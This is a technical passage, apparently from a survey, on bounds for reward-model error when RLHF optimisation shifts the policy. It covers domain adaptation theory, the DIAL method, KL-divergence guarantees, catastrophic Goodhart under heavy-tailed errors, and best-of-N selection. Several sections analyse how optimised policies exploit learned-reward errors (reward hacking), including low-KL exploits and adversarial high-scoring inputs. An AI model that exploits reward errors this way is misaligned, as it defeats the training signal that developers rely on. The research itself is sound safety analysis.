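$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\ell(\hat r,r^*)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\ell(\hat r,r^*)+\mathrm{disc}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi),$$

and $\lambda$ disappears. If the true reward lies outside $R$, write $r_S$ and $r_T$ for the members of $R$ that fit it best on the source and on the target. The general bound is

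$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\ell(\hat r,r^*)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\ell(\hat r,r_S)+\mathrm{disc}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\ell(r_S,r_T)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\ell(r_T,r^*).$$

The last two terms replace $\lambda$. This version requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute error. Squared error doesn't obey it, because two errors of 1 can add up to an error of 2, whose square is 4.

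With squared error, a developer can compute the discrepancy from unlabelled samples if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and the weight vector has length at most 1. The discrepancy is then four times the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the difference between the two policies' second-moment matrices (the averages of products of features). Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, correctness and flattery, and optimisation raises the mean square of flattery from 0.01 to 0.06 but leaves that of correctness unchanged. The discrepancy is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, however large the density ratios are. Most reward models also learn their features, though, which makes the class of possible reward functions far larger.

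### What the bound gives for an optimised policy

This bound still holds when an optimiser tends to favour over-rated responses, because it applies to every hypothesis in the class and every pair of distributions at once, and so covers whichever policy the optimiser finds. To estimate the divergence, the developer only has to draw fresh responses from the finished policy.

This generality has a drawback, which appears in the four cases used earlier to test the density-ratio bounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the class contains every function with values in that range, then the true reward is in the class and the discrepancy for absolute error is the total variation.

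| Case | Actual mean absolute error | √C × ε | Reference error + discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-error example, maximiser | 1 | 1 | 0.001 + 0.999 = 1 |
| Rare-error example, best-of-100 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.001 + 0.094 = 0.095 |
| Mild shift, both answers scored 0.1 too high | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Mild shift, only B scored too high, by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 |

The bound is exact for the maximiser, but it shows only that the learned reward can be as wrong as possible. The function class contains one function that scores the bad responses 1 and another that scores them 0, and the two agree on all other responses. They disagree on 0.1% of the reference policy's responses and on all of the maximiser's, so the discrepancy is almost at its maximum.

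For the mild shift, the domain adaptation bound is much looser than $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ because it adds the shift to the error instead of multiplying the two. Collecting enough labels to reduce the reward error to 0.01 would cut $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ to 0.017 but leave the domain adaptation bound above 0.4. A better reward model therefore barely lowers this bound once the policies are easy to tell apart.

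A narrower hypothesis class would lower the divergence. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that a class containing only the two constant hypotheses has zero divergence between any two distributions, while the class of all hypotheses gives the total variation. But a narrower class also fits the truth less well. If every function in the class gave bad and ordinary responses the same score, the discrepancy in the rare-error example would be zero, but $\lambda$ would be about 0.5 because responses worth 0.5 and responses worth 0 would have to share a score. The odd-and-even example avoids this trade-off because raters there follow a rule that a very small class contains.

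### The term that needs target labels

Estimating $\lambda$ requires the error of $h^*$ on the target, which requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough of those labels, nobody would need to adapt a source classifier. They could reasonably treat $\lambda$ as negligible for product reviews, because a classifier that weights positive words positively and negative words negatively should work for every product. It is harder to argue that one simple rule fits both ordinary responses and whatever responses an optimiser has found.

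The reference data reveal little about $\lambda$, as the earlier example of response length shows, with its straight-line reward model and true reward of $2L-L^2$. On the reference policy's lengths, between 0 and 1, the best line has a root mean squared error of 0.07. Suppose the new policy writes only responses of length 2, whose true reward is 0. The best line for both policies together passes through that point and has a root mean squared error of 0.42 on the reference responses, so $\lambda$ is 0.42. Nothing in the reference data would distinguish this case from one in which the true reward is close to a line everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues interpret overoptimisation in this way, as a shift in inputs combined with a reward class that does not contain the true reward. They note that even unlimited comparisons and training may then fail to produce the best policy.

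### Why no algorithm can do without both terms

The three-term bound describes a learner that uses no target data in training. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that adjusting the reward model to unlabelled responses from the new policy cannot work in general unless both the divergence and $\lambda$ are small.

Their theorems also let the learner assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the rule that labels them does not. RLHF satisfies this assumption by definition, since the true reward is the same function whichever policy produces the response. The assumption helps very little. The theorems combine it with either a small divergence or a small $\lambda$. In each case, for every learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling rule for which the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least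 1/2.

The odd and even lengths show why a small divergence is not enough. Suppose raters reject every answer with an odd number of words. The even answers might all be acceptable or all unacceptable, and the learner's data are identical in both cases. Any classifier it outputs is wrong about each even length in exactly one case, so its error rates on the even answers in the two cases add up to 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no length occurs in both domains. If the even answers are acceptable, $\lambda$ is 1.

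For an example with a small $\lambda$, suppose the reference policy writes answers of every length up to 990 words, but only odd lengths from 991 to 1,000. Raters accept all of these answers except those of 971 to 990 words. The new policy writes only even lengths above 990. If raters would accept its answers, the rule "accept everything" is right on the target and wrong on about 2% of the source. If they would reject them, the rule "accept below 971 words" is right on the target and wrong on about 1% of the source. So $\lambda$ is at most about 0.02 in either case, but the learner still can't tell which case it faces.

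Human preferences don't depend on whether a word count is odd. The examples work because the theorems don't limit how abruptly the label can change between similar inputs, and a realistic limit would rule them out. Even so, the conditions have to be quite specific. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the domains are closely related and that a small class contains a perfect target classifier. They find that the number of samples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although in some settings most of those samples can be unlabelled. This matters for reward models because the set of possible responses to a prompt is enormous.

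Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case results of this kind give too much weight to hard but rare problems. They instead assume a probability distribution over problems, each consisting of a source, a target and a true classifier. The best learner gives each target input the most probable label among the classifiers still consistent with the data. For two labels, any learner's average error is at least $U^2/4+e^{*2}$, where $e^*$ is the best learner's error and $U$ is the average remaining uncertainty about a target label, in bits.

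If the two possible labellings of the even lengths are equally likely, $U$ is 1 bit, $e^*$ is 0.5 and the lower limit is 0.5, the same as in the worst case. If one of them has a probability of 99%, $e^*$ falls to 0.01. The difficulty of the problem depends on how confident we can be in advance about the true reward of unfamiliar responses, not on the divergence between the policies, which is 0.004 in both cases. The method needs a probability distribution over possible true rewards, and it is unclear how to get a trustworthy one for human preferences.

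### Making the two distributions look alike

Many practical methods try to reduce the divergence by changing the representation, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts each input. A final layer predicts the label from this representation. These methods train the network to move the representations of source and target inputs towards the same distribution while keeping the source error low. Researchers call the result an invariant representation.

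Zhao and colleagues give a small example in which aligning the source and target distributions fails completely. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect on both, so $\lambda$ is zero. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both distributions fill the range from 0 to 1 and match exactly, but the positive half is the upper one for the source and the lower one for the target. Every classifier's source and target error rates now sum to 1, so lowering one raises the other. The alignment has removed the divergence but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

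*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) makes the same criticism of these methods, which minimise two terms of the bound but can increase the third without limit. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) attributes part of the damage to information that the representation discards. A feature that is useless on the source may be essential on the target, and its removal cannot be detected without target labels. The paper's bound measures how far the two domains fail to overlap, so responses that the reference policy never produces remain a problem.

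Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit for every method that aligns representations. Let $D_Y$ be the Jensen-Shannon distance (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that lies between 0 and 1) between the label frequencies of the two domains, and $D_Z$ the same distance between their representations. If $D_Y\ge D_Z$, then

$$\mathrm{err}_S+\mathrm{err}_T\ge\tfrac12\,(D_Y-D_Z)^2.$$

Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are acceptable and 90% of the optimised policy's are. With perfectly aligned representations, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.07 on the sum of the errors in the two domains. Counting directly gives a much higher lower bound of 0.4, because the classifier must label the same share of responses acceptable in both domains, while the true shares differ by 0.4.

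This is a problem for RLHF, which aims to make good responses more common. If the representations of old and new responses had identical distributions, so would their learned rewards, and the reward model would score the optimised policy no higher on average than the reference policy, however much the policy had improved. The reward model could still rank the new policy's responses against each other, which is mostly what further training needs. With pairwise labels, if the order of the two responses is random, each position wins half the time in both domains, so the lower limit becomes uninformative. The shifted-interval example does not depend on label frequencies, so the danger it illustrates remains.

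Alignment can help for a while. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to transfer between datasets of digit images, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving.

### DIAL: a reward model with aligned features

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) applies this approach to reward models with a method called DIAL, which uses labelled comparisons from a source domain and unlabelled responses from a target domain. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, which feeds two small output layers. One outputs the reward and is trained on the source comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other is a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between source and target embeddings, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution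 must move to turn it into the other. Training adjusts the critic to detect differences between the two domains' embeddings and the language model to remove those differences. Unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance stays finite when the distributions don't overlap.

The method's theoretical support is a bound with only two terms. Measure the error as the average of $\sigma(\hat r(\text{loser})-\hat r(\text{winner}))$, the probability that the learned reward gives to the wrong choice. If the learned reward changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the theorem states that

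$$\mathrm{err}_T\le\mathrm{err}_S+\tfrac K2\,W_1(S,T).$$

The bound has no $\lambda$ term, and the theorem assumes nothing about how the true reward behaves. A small counterexample shows that the bound does not hold in general. Two source responses are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, the one at 1 is better, and the learned reward is 4 times the position. The source error is $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.018. The target responses are at 0.01 and 1.01, but now the one at 0.01 is better. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, so the bound allows a target error of at most 0.038, but the actual target error is $\sigma(4)$, or 0.982.

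The gap in the proof is a step in the appendix that rewrites the error, an average over pairs whose winner and loser are known, as an average over single, unlabelled responses. This discards the information about which response won, which comes from the true reward. The rewritten quantity also depends on a second response drawn from the same domain, so it is a different function in each domain, but the Wasserstein argument only works if the function is the same in both. The inequality holds if $W_1$ is the distance between the distributions of ordered pairs, winner first, but measuring that distance requires target labels. Omitting $\lambda$ therefore amounts to assuming that matching responses in the two domains have matching preferences. Wu and Choudhury include a case where this fails among their limitations. If the task is to pick a vegetable out of a list of fruit in the source and a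 fruit out of a list of vegetables in the target, DIAL may align fruit with vegetables and learn the wrong rule.

The method may still work even though the theorem fails. The experiments used Gemma-2b, a small open language model, and compared DIAL with two reward models, one trained only on source labels and the other on target labels.

| Transfer | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
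|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formal to informal writing | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Short argument fragments to full essays | Pearson correlation with human scores | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 |

In the translation test, where the target texts are the source texts' counterparts in another language, alignment did as well as target labels. Matching responses have matching preferences in that test, so $\lambda$ should be small. Moving from fragments to essays changes what makes a text good, and DIAL closed only about 18% of the gap in that test. A simpler baseline that adds ordinary text prediction to the reward training reached 0.567 on the same test and slightly beat DIAL on rank correlation.

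All four targets are new languages, styles or tasks, and none was chosen for its high learned reward. A policy optimised against the reward model is a harder target, and Wu and Choudhury ran one small experiment of this kind. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 questions that it should either answer or refuse. Some were harmless questions that sounded alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes, they sampled one response per question from the current policy and used DIAL to align the reward model's features with those responses. True reward, measured by whether a larger language model judged that the policy had correctly answered or refused, rose faster than with a fixed reward model and ended higher on held-out questions. The runs with DIAL also gave the reward model extra training, so alignment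 may not account for the whole gain. The task also gives an optimiser few ways to exploit the reward, because the choice is only between answering and refusing.

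## Does a limit on KL divergence keep the learned reward reliable?

Developers usually control the KL divergence from the reference policy during training, but neither $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ nor the domain adaptation bound uses it. A small KL divergence guarantees a small change in the average reward error only if very large errors are extremely rare under the reference policy.

### From KL divergence to average error

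Write $K$ for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The guarantee rests on the entropy inequality, also known as the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. For any function $f$ of the response,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\;\le\;K+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

To prove it, multiply each reference probability by $e^{f(y)}$ and divide by $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^f]$, so that the results sum to one. Call this new distribution $\pi_f$. Then

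$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_f)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-f+\ln Z\Big]=K-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]+\ln Z,$$

and a KL divergence is never negative.

As before, let $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r^*(y)$ be the error on response $y$, and let $\bar e$ be its average under the reference policy. Setting $f=t(e-\bar e)$ for some $t>0$ gives a limit on the new policy's average error, provided that we can limit the average of $e^{t(e-\bar e)}$. The usual assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$:

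$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(e-\bar e)}\big]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every }t.$$

A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this with equality. Substituting and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\bar e\;\le\;\frac Kt+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the KL bound on reward error. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same steps to derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that this limit holds for any reward that is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, whatever the optimisation algorithm.

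The bound lets a developer turn a gain in learned reward into a guaranteed gain in true reward. The constant $\bar e$ cancels when we compare the new policy with the reference policy, so

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and training has raised the average learned reward by 2 at a KL divergence of 4 nats. Then $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ is 1.41, and the average true reward must have risen by at least 0.59.

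### Comparison with the coverage bound

The coverage coefficient is the average density ratio $w$ under the new policy, and $K$ is the average of $\ln w$. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\ln C=\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln w]=K,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad C\ge e^K.$$

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats KL and $\ln C$ as Rényi divergences of order 1 and order 2. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. The table compares the factors by which the two bounds multiply the error. Its last column gives $\sqrt C$ for a policy that exponentially reweights a normally distributed reward, as the exact solution under a KL penalty does.

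| K (nats) | $\sqrt{2K}$ | Smallest possible $\sqrt C$ | $\sqrt C$ with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 12 | 148 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 148 | 22,026 |

However, the coverage bound multiplies its factor by the root mean squared error $\varepsilon$, while the KL bound multiplies its factor by $\sigma$, which must also be large enough to account for the most extreme errors. In the rare-error example, where the learned reward is too high by 1 on one response in a thousand, $\varepsilon$ is 0.032 but the smallest valid $\sigma$ is 0.27. The policy that maximises the learned reward has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, so the KL bound is $0.27\times3.7$, or almost exactly 1. The actual over-rating and the coverage bound $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ are also 1, so the KL bound is no tighter for this policy, despite its much smaller factor.

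A developer can estimate the average squared error from a moderate number of accurately labelled responses. Estimating $\sigma$ is much harder, because it can depend on errors too rare to appear in any sample.

### An enormous error on very rare behaviour

Keep the mean squared error at 0.001, but put all of it on a behaviour that the reference policy produces once in a billion responses. The error there must be 1,000, since $1000^2\times10^{-9}=0.001$. Now consider a policy that chooses this behaviour 1% of the time and otherwise acts like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is

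$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\ln 0.99\approx0.15\text{ nats},$$

and its learned reward is too high by $0.01\times1000=10$ on average. Anyone who used $\varepsilon$ in place of $\sigma$ would have predicted an over-rating of at most 0.017. The valid $\sigma$ is about 155, but a million responses from the reference policy would have only a 0.1% chance of including the behaviour that makes it so large.

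The coverage coefficient does reflect the change. It is about $0.01^2/10^{-9}=100{,}000$, so $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ is $316\times0.0316=10$, which matches the over-rating. If we make the error a thousand times larger and the behaviour a million times rarer, the mean squared error stays at 0.001. A policy that chooses the behaviour just once in 100,000 responses is then over-rated by 10. Its KL divergence falls to 0.0002 nats, while $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ remains 10.

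A KL penalty can suppress this behaviour only if it also suppresses nearly every other change to the policy. In the original version, the exact solution multiplies the behaviour's probability by about $e^{1000/\beta}$. Keeping that probability to 1% requires a penalty strength $\beta$ of about 62. At that strength, an ordinary response whose reward is higher by 1 becomes only 1.6% more probable. Training therefore barely improves ordinary responses, although the learned reward rises by about 10. With a $\beta$ of 10, the policy would almost always produce the behaviour.

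Policies with the same KL divergence can also differ greatly in how much they exploit the error. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, best-of-$N$ has a KL divergence of at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which is 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. Best-of-1,000 makes any response at most 1,000 times as likely, so the behaviour adds at most 0.001 to the policy's over-rating. Another policy with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats could choose the behaviour 31% of the time and be over-rated by more than 300.

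### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this kind of example into a general theorem. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{ax}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }a>0.$$

Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. For a heavy-tailed reward, the average of $e^{tX}$ is infinite for every positive $t$, so the entropy inequality gives no limit.

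Their theorem states that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of rewards above it to $c/t$. Since all those rewards exceed $t$, this adds at least about $c$ to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

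$$\frac ct\times\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

If the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, the logarithm is $3\ln t$, and the KL divergence needed for a given gain approaches zero as the threshold $t$ rises. If the probability is $e^{-x}$, the logarithm is $t$ and the divergence needed stays near $c$. For a normal distribution, the logarithm grows like $t^2$, so the same gain requires more divergence at a higher threshold.

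The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response. One can reweight whole responses according to their reward, then calculate the next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. According to a second theorem, when the tails are light, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

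Kwa and colleagues apply one result to the error in the learned reward and the other to the true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high learned reward while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

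A small KL divergence rules out a collapse in true reward when the true reward is light-tailed. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy at 0.15 nats cannot average more than 0.28 below the reference policy. The developer still loses the improvement that training was supposed to bring. The outcome is worse if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, with rare disasters. If the one-in-a-billion behaviour has a true reward of −999 and a learned reward of 1, a policy that chooses it 1% of the time lowers the average true reward by about 10, still at only 0.15 nats.

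A real language model's rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. Mroueh notes that most reward models have no built-in limit on their scores, because their final layer is linear and can output any number.

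Developers could bound the learned reward by squashing or clipping its scores. If the learned and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 1 and the average error can rise by at most $\sqrt{2K}$. This rules out unlimited over-rating at a small KL divergence, but the guarantee is weak. For best-of-4, $\sqrt{2K}$ is already 1.13, while no policy can be over-rated by more than 1. Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would remove its incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

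Work on bounded rewards sometimes uses "heavy tail" in another sense. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scale learned rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and model the probability of a score within $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$. They call the tail heavy when $\kappa$ is large, meaning that many responses score near the maximum. With $\kappa=4$, 56% of responses are within 0.1 of the maximum, compared with only 0.01% when $\kappa=0.25$. Hsu and colleagues argue for more cautious selection when the tail is heavy in this sense, but $\kappa$ gives no information about rare, enormous errors.

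### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove an encouraging result for light-tailed error. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and are independent of each other under the reference policy, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Independence is what makes this work. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}=e^{r^*/\beta}\times e^{e/\beta}$. If the two factors are independent, the second has no effect on the distribution of true reward, which ends up exactly as it would with a perfect reward model and the same $\beta$. The error only wastes some of the KL divergence. If both parts are normal with standard deviation 1, the true reward rises by $\sqrt K$, compared with $\sqrt{2K}$ for a perfect reward model at the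 same divergence. (The tails must be lighter than exponential for the limit to make sense. With exponential tails, the penalised objective becomes infinite once $\beta$ is small enough.)

The conclusion can fail if the error is not independent of the true reward, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest learned rewards then come almost entirely from responses in that middle range with large errors. If one keeps only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, the average true reward therefore levels off as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because responses with true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller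 error to pass the threshold.

The true reward can also fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks where each response is either correct or incorrect. They show that if both kinds have normally distributed scores, best-of-N first improves and then declines towards zero accuracy whenever correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. The highest incorrect score overtakes the highest correct score at roughly

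$$N=e^{(m/s)^2/2},$$

where $m$ is the lead of correct responses in mean score and $s$ is the amount by which the standard deviation of incorrect responses is larger. If correct responses score 1 higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this happens at about N = 260.

A KL penalty does not prevent the decline in accuracy. Suppose half the reference policy's responses are correct and the score distributions are the same as before. As the penalty weight $\beta$ falls, the accuracy of the optimal policy under the penalty rises to 67% at $\beta=0.69$, returns to 50% at $\beta=0.345$ and drops to 2.6% at $\beta=0.2$. All the score distributions here have normal tails.

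Yano and colleagues found the same pattern in real scores. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a maths or coding problem. Correct responses had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, but incorrect responses often had the larger variance. This supports the explanation Kwa and colleagues suggested for why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimisation even though open reward models seemed to have light tails.

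Limited preference data restrict the gain as well. Aouad and colleagues model true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma_*$, so that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset. With $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all responses suitable for any given prompt, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma_*\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.001, this stops rising at about 6.4 nats. The figure is only illustrative, because real rewards are not independent across similar responses. Still, in this model the useful KL divergence grows very slowly with the amount of data.

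### What the measured tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

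They also ran an automated search for high-scoring inputs. The best one scored only slightly above ordinary text, so using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. It was also so improbable that using it this often would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence. Such an input could not produce a low-KL failure, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Later measurements on ordinary responses agree. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 completions from each of two partial answers to a competition maths problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent open reward model. Most of the scores were irregularly distributed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

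These studies measure the learned reward, not its error. Light-tailed scores make a heavy-tailed error unlikely, but extreme errors and extreme true rewards could in principle cancel out. More importantly, a sample of 16,000 scores is too small to reveal an error that occurs once in a billion responses. A smooth curve through those scores supports a claim about rarer responses only if the pattern continues beyond the data.

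*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that, for toxicity scores, estimates of tail shape are fragile even within the data. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index, a standard measure of heaviness, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 also falsely appeared heavy-tailed until Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or check whether their result held at different thresholds. Even a perfectly measured tail index would not always show whether a distribution is heavy-tailed by the theorem's definition, because the lognormal, which is heavy-tailed by that definition, has an index of zero, as does the normal, which is not.

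Zhang and colleagues accept that open reward models usually appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy under a KL penalty to find weaknesses in one of the Skywork reward models, the upper tail of the model's scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. This is consistent with the earlier measurements, because the KL bound concerns the tail under the reference policy, though it shows that some responses that ordinary sampling seldom produces get extreme scores.

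### Would training find a low-KL failure?

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but not that training arrives at one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that many policies score well on the penalised objective and that the result depends on how training proceeds. They think it is more likely that the learned reward and the KL divergence will both keep growing, which could still allow the true reward to improve.

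Ordinary training probably won't exploit the rarest errors in the reward model, because reinforcement learning reinforces only responses that the policy has produced, and a policy close to the reference would almost never produce a one-in-a-billion behaviour. This argument is weaker when an error comes in degrees. A habit that the reward model slightly overrates may appear once in a thousand responses. Training makes the habit more common, and more extreme versions then start to appear. The policy can gradually reach behaviour that the reference policy would almost never produce.

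A cap on KL divergence can itself push training toward exploiting errors in the learned reward. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error, and how severe that error is. At a fixed KL divergence, the policy can exploit more severe errors by either lowering response quality or exploiting errors less often. Once most of the learned reward comes from exploitation, lowering quality reduces that reward less than exploiting errors less often does.

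Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe low-KL failures that do not need heavy tails and may be easier to find. Their reference policy predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor cannot rule out simple behaviours, even ones the person would never choose. If it gives such a behaviour a probability of one in a million, a policy that always chooses it adds only $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8 nats, of KL divergence for the whole course of action. Cohen and colleagues prove for an idealised predictor that a policy can wait for an unprecedented event and then pursue almost the highest possible reward. The KL divergence this requires depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the event, and it grows extremely slowly with more training data.

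The idealised predictor is impossible to compute, so the theorem does not apply directly to existing models. To test whether the mechanism matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The base model gave noticeable probability to simple behaviours, and in this experiment ordinary training found a policy that exploited this, of the kind the penalty was supposed to exclude. The researchers describe the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad".

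## Which selection and training rules reach the best possible guarantee?

No algorithm can guarantee a regret below about $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy $\pi^*$. Best-of-N can have higher regret than this even with the best possible N, and so can training under a KL penalty. A penalty on chi-squared divergence achieves this bound up to a constant factor. Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

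### Best-of-N with the best possible N

As derived earlier, best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This limits its over-rating to $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$, so a smaller N gives a tighter bound. But if N is too small, the draws may not include the good responses that $\pi^*$ would produce.

To measure that loss, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a hypothetical sampler that uses $\pi^*$. The sampler goes through N draws from the reference policy and accepts each with probability $\min(w^*/M,1)$, where $w^*$ is the response's density ratio between $\pi^*$ and the reference policy, and $M$ is a threshold. If no density ratio exceeds $M$, the accepted response follows $\pi^*$ exactly. Otherwise the sampler produces responses with ratios above $M$ too rarely, but the total probability lost is at most $C/M$. The chance that it accepts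 none of the N draws is roughly $e^{-N/M}$.

Best-of-N takes the highest-scoring of the same N draws, so its learned reward is at least as high as the sampler's. Setting $M=N/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and adding the over-rating gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_N)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The bound requires N to be at least a constant times $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

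The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. If we ignore the constants and the logarithm, the sum $C/N+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$ is smallest at $N=(2C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, where it equals about $1.9\,(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. For $C=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best N is 54 and the sum is 0.11, compared with 0.014 for $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$. The ratio between the two grows as the reward model improves, because cutting the reward error to an eighth also cuts $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ to an eighth but cuts the best-of-N bound only to a quarter.

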